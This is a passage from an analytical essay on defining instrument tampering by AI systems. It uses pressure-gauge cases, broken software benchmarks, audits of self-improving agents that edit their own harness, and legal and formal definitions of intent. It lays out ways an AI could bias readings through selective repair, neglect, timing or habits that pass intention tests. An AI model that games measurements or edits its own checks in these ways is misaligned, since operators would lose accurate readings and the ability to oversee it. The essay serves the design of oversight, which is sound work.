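This permits the test if another gauge stays in service throughout, and forbids it if the gauge is the only one. Both results match common sense, but the time limit is crude, since a test that takes 61 minutes because of a stiff bolt counts as tampering. The NRC's system handles overruns better, because a late test starts a countdown to shutdown but isn't treated as sabotage. The plant could similarly require the AI to lower the pressure if the gauge isn't back in service within the hour.

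Suppose the tank is filling and a fitting on the only working gauge begins to leak, so the readings drop below the true pressure. No procedure exists for this fitting, and nobody is available to sign a permit. The AI could stop the leak by tightening a nut, but the rule forbids it from doing so.

One answer is that the AI can stop filling the tank and lower the pressure, which protects the tank whatever the gauge shows, so it doesn't need to keep the gauge working. In NRC's worked examples, operators likewise shut the reactor down if they can't restore the equipment in time. The owners lose some production but don't have to authorize improvised repairs.

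That answer fails where stopping is dangerous, as with a patient's heart monitor during an operation, so the owners need an emergency procedure for such cases. It might allow any repair that people can easily reverse, require the AI to announce the repair at once, and treat the instrument as out of service until somebody has checked it. But a procedure for unforeseen repairs has to leave some judgement to whoever carries them out, and an AI that gains from low readings could use that freedom to overstate emergencies or time them to suit itself.

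### Software tests as instruments

A software test fits the definition of an instrument. It measures whether the code does what it should, and its reading is "pass" or "fail". AI agents that write code often have access to the tests too, and sometimes a test is broken.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how common broken tests can be. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to compare models. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these problems (82 of 138).

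In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One problem came from a code change that had fixed three faults, but the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

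Like gauges that read too high, these tests report a fault where there is none. The figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. The audit was also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since a model would tend to pass those and OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

An agent that deletes the requirement for get_annotation repairs the test in this case. In another project, other programs might call the function by that name, and deleting the same line would hide a real defect. The edit is the same in both projects, as the turn of the screw is in cases B and C, so only someone who knows what the project requires can tell whether it repairs the test or hides a defect. Under a rule based on procedure, the agent could propose and explain the edit, but the original test would count until a reviewer who didn't benefit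 from the agent's score decided whether to accept the change.

Such reviews take a lot of work and can still miss faults. Six engineers for each of 138 problems makes at least 828 reviews, before the second team began. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tests, and three experts had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems. The 82 flawed problems all passed that review. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI later withdrew this endorsement too, after a review found flaws in about 30% of the tasks. An agent that refused to touch any approved test would have left all of these faults in place and still counted as a good technician under the definition.

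### Changes to an agent's own harness

Some AI agents are allowed to change much more than a test. A language model usually works inside a harness, a program that gives it tools and memory, runs its work and records the results. Self-improving agents edit this harness, try out the new version and keep it if it scores well. The harness contains the instruments that measure whether an edit helped, so the agent can alter those too.

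Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, proposed a way to separate legitimate edits from tampering. They list seven obligations, and an edit that breaks one of them counts as tampering:

- A measurement must support the conclusion that people draw from it.
- A record must match what it represents.
- An edit must follow the procedure that governs the computation or decision.
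- Actions must stay within the permitted boundaries.
- Protected files and data must remain intact.
- Every result must carry its correct source and version.
- Nothing required may be missing when somebody makes a judgement.

The obligations on procedure and on protected files draw partly on Clark and Wilson's model. Wang and colleagues also record which function of the harness an edit affects, such as evaluating results or selecting the next version. They require that auditors be able to answer both questions by comparing the harness before and after the edit, without considering the AI's intent or whether the edit benefited the AI. The answers still depend on the designers' intent, because somebody has to state which files are protected, which procedure governs a decision, and what a measurement is for.

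The list also leaves room for dispute when two obligations conflict. Suppose an agent, without asking anyone, corrects a test that wrongly rejects good code. The measurement now supports its conclusion better, but the agent has broken the procedure. Since one breach is enough, the edit counts as tampering, although many programmers would call it an unauthorized repair. Wang and colleagues treat a whole system, ScientistOne, as a boundary case. It carries out research and doesn't develop its own harness, but its agents modify their workspaces and shared settings.

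Real harness edits come without reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues created labeled examples. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits. One edit in each pair broke a specified obligation, while the other was in the same place and had the same apparent purpose but broke none. Each edit's label came from the instruction given to the model, and people checked a subset. These pairs resemble B and C more closely than the vault programs used to study measurement tampering do, but the two edits in a pair still differ in their text, unlike the acts in B and C.

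Language models did fairly well as auditors at judging a specified edit. Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4% correctly and GPT 5.6 Luna 89.6%. Finding the edits was harder. Luna located 74.9% of the inserted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts, while GPT 5.6 Sol located 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%. In the classification task, even the best auditors correctly named the broken obligation for only about half of all tampering edits, including the ones they missed. This is a weakness for a rule-based definition, because an accusation of tampering should identify which rule was broken.

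Wang and colleagues then used Luna, which was much cheaper than Sol, to audit the published records of five systems.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Total findings | Average still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 145 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 425 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 21 | 0.3 |

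These are an AI auditor's findings, not confirmed cases. If Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each of ten harmless edits in a change, it would flag at least one 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the inserted ones, which Wang and colleagues designed to resemble tampering. They checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the rates in the table still include any remaining mistakes. Luna also misses some tampering, which lowers the rates.

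Not every finding means that a score was wrong. Half of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% of those in ADAS concerned edits that broke a governing procedure. Some of these edits may have corrupted a measurement, and others may have improved the harness without approval. A plant that counted every adjustment made without a permit as tampering would similarly group harmful adjustments with useful ones.

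The persistence of problems is more worrying, even allowing for errors in the findings. In HyperAgents and DGM, some problems reported from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Each new version builds on an earlier one, so a corrupted instrument may help select every later version. A check after every change, as in the rule for the gauges, would limit this, provided the agent can't edit the check.

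### The trusted party and the approved procedure

In a specification, a permit is a variable that is either open or closed, so the definition by procedure is easier to formalize than any definition that refers to the true pressure. But the owners care about permits only because they expect a signature to mean that a competent person has looked at the gauge. The world model has to include this as an assumption, and a proof that the AI followed the rule can't confirm it.

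The signer must also be independent. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 adjustments, of which 50 are wrong. A technician who checks them independently and misses 10% of errors lets 5 through. A second copy of the same AI system might make the same mistakes and miss 80%, letting 40 through. Both arrangements satisfy the formula, since another party signs each permit. As AI systems take over more of the checking, a rule that requires another party's signature will become less informative unless it specifies who counts as independent.

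Somebody must have judged the procedure sound, using knowledge that is no longer stated in the rule. The designers knew which pressures mattered, and a metrologist knew that the piston and weights were accurate. This knowledge can go out of date while the approval stays valid. For example, the re-zeroing procedure for the old gauges might not account for temperature, which matters for the vibrating gauge.

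The owners can revise procedures, which gives the definition an advantage over a fixed range for each parameter. When the AI wants to install an instrument that nobody foresaw, it can request a new procedure, and the reviewers can examine the actual device. But whoever approves procedures then also decides what counts as tampering. If the AI drafts the new procedure, supplies the test results and explains them to a reviewer who has no other source of information, the reviewer's approval adds little to the AI's own opinion.

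## The reason for the service, its timing and the choice of instruments

A permit usually covers one adjustment and a check usually tests one gauge, so an AI can have a permit for every adjustment it makes, pass every check, and still mislead an operator by choosing which gauges to service and when.

Case G is the clearest example. Suppose the true pressure is 9.8 bar and the offsets are now +0.5 bar on five gauges and −0.5 bar on the other five. Re-zeroing only the high ones lowers the average reading from 9.8 to 9.55 bar, so an alarm based on the average doesn't sound until the true pressure passes 10.25 bar. Under a definition that applies to one act on one gauge at a time, all five adjustments count as repairs rather than tampering.

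The AI can get a similar result by servicing all the gauges, but some more often than others. Suppose five gauges drift up by 0.05 bar a month and five drift down by the same amount. The AI re-zeroes the first group monthly and the second group yearly. Just before the yearly service, the first group reads 0.05 bar too high and the second 0.6 bar too low, so the average of all ten is 0.275 bar too low.

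### Neglect

An AI can also produce the result of case C without touching anything. After a year without service, the gauge that loses 0.05 bar a month is in the same condition as the accurate gauge after the adjustment in C. A rule that only forbids certain acts doesn't cover this, because the AI hasn't acted. In case G, too, the remaining error comes entirely from the five gauges that the AI left alone.

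A specification therefore needs duties as well as prohibitions. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that an AI system that cooperates with correction should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least notify its programmers. Reporting is easier to require than repair, since an AI can report a fault even when it lacks the spare part or permit to fix it. But the duty covers only faults the AI knows about, so an AI that prefers low readings could avoid testing gauges it suspects of reading low.

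### Odometers

U.S. law distinguishes repairing an odometer from tampering with it by both intent and outcome. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, section 32703, nobody may disconnect, reset or alter an odometer "intending to change the mileage registered by the odometer". Section 32704 allows a person to service, repair or replace an odometer if it shows the same mileage afterwards. If that is impossible, the person must set it to zero, and the owner must attach a notice to the left door frame giving the old mileage and the date.

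The outcome rule works because an odometer is a counter. A car in a workshop gains almost no miles, so an honest mechanic has no reason to change the total. Resetting the odometer to zero doesn't lose the total either. If the notice records 62,000 miles and the odometer later shows 5,000, the total is 67,000.

A pressure gauge has no total to preserve. The repair in case B has to change the reading from 10.4 to 9.8, because 10.4 was wrong. A rule that the reading must stay the same through a repair would forbid B along with C, and it would allow a repair that left the gauge jammed at its old value. Setting a gauge to zero and attaching a notice would be worse, because the alarm would stay silent at dangerous pressures.

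The intent rule doesn't work for gauges, for much the same reason. An honest mechanic rarely wants to change an odometer reading, so intending to change it is good evidence of fraud. But anyone who re-zeroes a gauge intends to change its reading.

Even for odometers, the outcome rule puts continuity before accuracy. If an odometer stops working for 3,000 miles and a mechanic then repairs it without changing the total, it will read 3,000 miles too low from then on. The law requires a seller who knows the reading is wrong to tell the buyer that the actual mileage is unknown. It also covers one kind of neglect by prohibiting anyone from driving a vehicle on the road, with intent to defraud, if they know that its odometer is disconnected or not working.

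### Repairs under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act forbids people to remove emission controls from a vehicle or knowingly disable them after its sale. An exemption in 42 U.S.C. 7522 depends on both purpose and outcome, since the act must be meant as a repair and the device must work properly afterwards. The exemption also covers a necessary and temporary step in repairing something else.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained this exemption to makers of off-road diesel engines in a January 2026 letter, *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control*. Some of these engines have an "inducement" system, which limits the engine when the emission controls have a fault, to push the owner to repair them. A mechanic may need to override the limit while working. EPA allows this if the engine returns to its certified configuration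 before going back into service. The override should end automatically once the repair is complete, and the limit should return if the fault remains. The trucking-press article *EPA mandate*, from CCJ, quotes similar wording from EPA's July 2026 guidance for road vehicles.

The certified configuration is a range the designers intended, but EPA applies it only when the engine returns to service. The engine may therefore pass through bad states during a repair, which the intended-range definition also needed to allow.

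If the device must work properly in the end, that requirement alone excludes an adjustment like the one in C. The requirement about purpose then matters mainly while the work is unfinished, because a mechanic repairing a control and an owner who wants to run without it may both have switched it off.

EPA treats diagnostic systems more strictly than the equipment they monitor. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm's account of the recent changes, explains that since 1974 EPA has not treated a repair as tampering if the person has a "reasonable basis" for knowing that it won't harm emissions. EPA's November 2020 policy excludes on-board diagnostics, the systems that report the status of a vehicle's emission controls, so altering them can lead to enforcement whatever the effect on emissions. This makes sense because a test may show that an altered vehicle is clean today, but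 without working diagnostics its owner may get no warning when that changes. Criminal enforcement has weakened since the Justice Department ordered prosecutors in January 2026 to drop criminal tampering charges under the Clean Air Act.

### Would the AI do it anyway?

If the same adjustment can be a repair or tampering, a natural thought is that the AI's motive makes the difference:

A change to an instrument is tampering if the AI makes it in order to get a favourable reading.

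The relevant reasons are the AI's own, not the designers' purpose for the instrument. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a way to define them precisely. It assumes that an agent has beliefs about what its actions cause and maximizes expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome.

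*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this idea. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

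For gauges, the verdict depends on which outcome one tests. Suppose the outcome is "the gauge shows 9.8". An honest technician in case B would not adjust the gauge if it were already going to show 9.8 at a true pressure of 9.8, so by this test she intends the reading just as a saboteur does. The test should use an outcome that an honest technician doesn't need, such as the alarm staying silent.

In this example, three AIs know the gauge's true offset, and each loses 1 if it turns the screw. The first gains 2 if the gauge ends up accurate, the second gains 2 for accuracy and 6 if the alarm stays silent, and the third gains only the 6 for silence. The table shows what each AI does as things stand and what it would do if the alarm were certain to stay silent whatever the AI did.

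| What the AI values | Case B | Case B, silence guaranteed | Case C | Case C, silence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Adjusts | Adjusts | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Accuracy and silence | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts | Leaves it |
| Silence | Adjusts | Leaves it | Adjusts | Leaves it |

The AI with mixed reasons gets 7 from adjusting the gauge in B. With silence guaranteed, it would get only 6 from leaving the gauge alone, so it would still make the repair. In C it gets 5 from adjusting, but with silence guaranteed it would get 8 from leaving the gauge alone. A rule that counts an adjustment as tampering if the AI would not make it with silence guaranteed therefore classifies both of its adjustments correctly. But the rule also counts the repair in B as tampering when it is made by the AI that values only silence, although that repair leaves the gauge accurate. This may be a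 fair judgement of the AI, but the plant's owners would still want the repair.

### Agents with several reasons

Formal definitions of intention classify the AI with mixed reasons differently. In case B, the AI would still adjust the gauge if it were guaranteed only silence or only accuracy, but it would leave the gauge alone if it were guaranteed both, since together they are worth 8 and the adjustment is worth 7. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act, and count everything in that set as intended. Ward and colleagues do the same, and give the example of a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, but would not donate for any one of these alone.

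By these definitions, the AI intends to silence the alarm in both B and C. A specification that forbade this intention would stop the AI from making a repair it would have made anyway. The simpler question of whether the AI would still act if the alarm didn't matter seems more useful here.

However, the simpler question fails when an AI has two improper reasons and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who sets a bomb to kill two people and would have set it to kill either one. A test of each death separately finds no intention to kill either person, because he would still set the bomb if that person were safe from it. In the plant, a low reading might both silence the alarm and allow the AI to run the tank harder. If each benefit is worth 6, the AI would make the adjustment in C even if one of them were guaranteed. The test therefore has to guarantee every improper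 benefit at once, which requires someone to list them.

A definition by motive also leaves out harm that the AI foresees but doesn't want. Suppose an AI lowers every gauge by 0.6 because a uniform procedure saves time. It knows that this will hide high pressures, but hiding them is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. The definition leaves out honest mistakes too, since an AI that lowers an accurate gauge because it wrongly believes the gauge reads 0.6 too high intends a repair. The alarm is just as late in these cases as it is after sabotage, though people may reasonably blame these AIs less than a saboteur.

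### Finding out what an AI intends

A verifier would need a model of the AI's beliefs and goals to apply a definition based on motive. Ward and colleagues propose inferring intentions from behaviour instead, by guaranteeing an outcome and observing whether the agent changes what it does. For example, engineers could tell the AI that the alarm will be disconnected for the day and see whether it still re-zeroes gauges that read high.

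Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every possible change to its environment and abandons its original policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 approximately meets the first condition. But the test can mislead. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but more likely the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

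Habits cause the opposite error. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it kept running to the end, so by the test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Yet the coin's position during training explains why the agent learned to run there. An AI whose training penalized alarms could acquire a habit of re-zeroing only the gauges that read high. It would keep doing so with the alarm disconnected, and so pass the test, while the average reading stayed too low.

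Case G can also defeat the test when the AI does respond to the alarm. Suppose the AI gains 1 for each accurate gauge and 6 if the alarm stays silent, and the true pressure is 10.24 bar. If it corrects only the five high gauges, the average reading falls to 9.99 and the alarm stays silent, so the AI gets 11. If it corrects all ten, the average stays at 10.24 and the alarm sounds, so it gets 10. It therefore corrects only the high gauges. With silence guaranteed, it would correct all ten and get 16. Each repair it makes passes the test because it would have made that repair anyway. Only its decision to leave the low gauges uncorrected fails.

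Testing an omission requires an alternative to compare it with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with a reference set of alternatives, which is often just the default of doing nothing. They note that this doesn't work when the act is the default, and suggest that the set may also include what society regards as the moral choice. For a neglected gauge, the natural alternative is the service it should have received. A definition by motive can therefore cover neglect only if somebody has specified which services the AI must perform.

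### Policies that can't push the result

Other researchers restrict how an agent's whole policy can affect what people or programs learn, regardless of the agent's motives. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, asking either one is a genuine way to learn.

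Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't shift its expected result. Let hₘ be the history so far, hₙ a complete history, π the agent's policy and ξ its prior beliefs about the environment. Let e(hₙ) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability that the process gives each one after hₙ. The process is unriggable if, for every hₘ,

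Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ) is the same for every policy π,

where the sum runs over all complete histories. They also define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the probabilities it gives are those of an observer learning about a reward function that depends only on the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Their paper doesn't discuss gauges, but one can replace e with the ten-gauge average. At a true pressure of 9.8 bar, the AI can leave the average at 9.8 by servicing all the gauges or none, lower it to 9.55 by servicing only the high ones, or raise it to 10.05 by servicing only the low ones. Choosing which gauges to service is like choosing which parent to ask, so the condition detects the problem in case G.

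Taken literally, however, the condition also rules out the choice to make an honest repair. In case B the reading is 10.4 if the AI leaves the gauge alone and 9.8 if it removes the offset, so the result depends on the policy. One solution is to compare the AI's policy with a prescribed service policy π₀, such as "test every gauge and remove any offset found". If M(h) is the average reading after history h, the condition becomes

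Σ P(h | x, π) M(h) = Σ P(h | x, π₀) M(h) for every true pressure x.

In case B both policies give 9.8. In C the prescribed policy finds no offset and leaves the reading at 10.4, while the AI lowers it to 9.8. In G the prescribed policy gives 9.8 and the AI's gives 9.55. The condition also covers neglect, because an AI that leaves a drifting gauge alone departs from π₀. It doesn't require anyone to know the AI's motive, but somebody has to choose the reference standard that π₀ needs to find the offsets.

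The comparison with a fixed policy resembles a method that Armstrong and colleagues use to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that would have been written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

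The condition has to hold at each pressure separately, as another of their examples illustrates. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gains by losing. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, if both pressures are equally likely, the gauge that swaps 9.8 and 10.4 has the same average reading as an accurate gauge. The policy-level definition of interference permitted this gauge, but comparing the readings at each pressure reveals the swap.

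Like the accuracy condition, this condition needs a separate limit on scatter, because an AI could randomly shift an accurate gauge up or down by 0.6 without changing the expected reading.

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child's choice as a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, the learning process gives each career a probability of one half. The agent therefore never asks and goes straight to the money. It expects a reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward function it gets −0.1, while an agent using the counterfactual method gets 0.9. An AI neglects its duty in the same way if it avoids testing a gauge because the test would raise the reading.

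Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while it runs. The plant would have this problem if its technicians revised π₀ on the AI's advice.

### An AI that wants only better information

A different approach is to design an AI that has no reason to bias its instruments. Everitt and colleagues give an example in their result about agents that treat user data as evidence. They use the general causal principle that if an observation can affect an agent's reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

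Their result for user data depends on three assumptions. The data must not affect the state of the world directly, must not reveal how the world will behave, and must not enter into the reward. The second doesn't transfer to gauges, whose purpose is to provide information about the world. The other two can fail in the plant:

- Readings affect the world without the AI's help, because the alarm and the operator respond to them. If a silent alarm keeps a profitable tank running, the AI can gain by lowering the reading.
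- Readings enter into the reward if the AI's training penalizes alarms.

The owners can avoid the second problem by rewarding the AI for something other than quiet alarms. The first problem is harder to avoid, because a gauge used to check the AI has to affect someone other than the AI. The principle therefore works better for gauges that only the AI reads than for gauges that people rely on for safety.

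Even if every assumption holds, such an AI may have no reason to repair a gauge. Once it knows that a gauge reads 0.5 too low, it can add 0.5 to each reading, and it would learn nothing more by re-zeroing the gauge. The AI would have no motive to select gauges as in case G, but it could still leave the operator with ten wrong ones.

A desire for information can also cause trouble. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what they want. In the plant, an AI might take gauges offline too often for tests, or raise the pressure to see how the gauges respond.

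### Fixed schedules, random selection and servicing everything

Since owners can't count on the AI's motives, they may prefer to choose the order of service themselves. Suppose they fix a schedule before anyone knows the offsets, and the AI services one gauge a month in numerical order. It can no longer pick the high gauges, and a missed service is easy to detect. But the five high gauges may happen to be numbers 1 to 5, perhaps because they came from the same batch. The average then falls to 9.55 after five months and returns to 9.8 after ten. If the low gauges were equally likely to come first, the expected average is still 9.8, but an operator in the fifth month still sees 9.55. She could avoid the problem by averaging only the gauges already serviced, though she would start with just one.

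The schedule also delays repairs, since a gauge that breaks the day after its service waits ten months for the next one. If the AI is allowed to bring urgent repairs forward, it can call the high gauges urgent and leave the low ones to the schedule, which brings back case G.

Random selection removes any fixed order. If a random draw picks five of the ten gauges each month, the first draw contains 2.5 high ones on average, so the expected average stays at 9.8. But individual draws vary. Of the 252 possible sets of five, 26 contain at least four high gauges, so the average reads at least 0.15 too low after about 10% of draws, and at least 0.15 too high equally often. An AI that could secretly discard draws would need about ten attempts to get a set that favours it, so someone else has to supply the random numbers. Random selection can also leave a gauge unserviced for months, since each gauge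 has about a 3% chance of missing five draws in a row.

Under an all-or-none rule, the AI must service all ten gauges or leave them all alone. In case G, either choice leaves the average at 9.8. But the AI can still choose which to do, so in a plant with two tanks it can repeat case G by selecting tanks instead of gauges. Suppose every gauge reads 0.5 too high on the first tank and 0.5 too low on the second. The AI services all the gauges on the first tank and none on the second, where the alarm stays silent until the pressure passes 10.5 bar.

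The rule works better if each tank has a fixed service date, so that the AI doesn't decide which gauges to service or when. The AI would still have to service the gauges one at a time to keep enough of them working. If someone else drew the order at random, the AI couldn't choose when the average dips.

Faults that appear between services need a rule that treats high and low readings alike. For example, the owners could require an inspection whenever a gauge differs from the average of the others by more than 0.7 bar in either direction. The monitor can calculate this difference, so the inspection doesn't depend on the AI noticing the fault. A drift that all ten gauges share wouldn't trigger an inspection, so it would remain until the next scheduled check.
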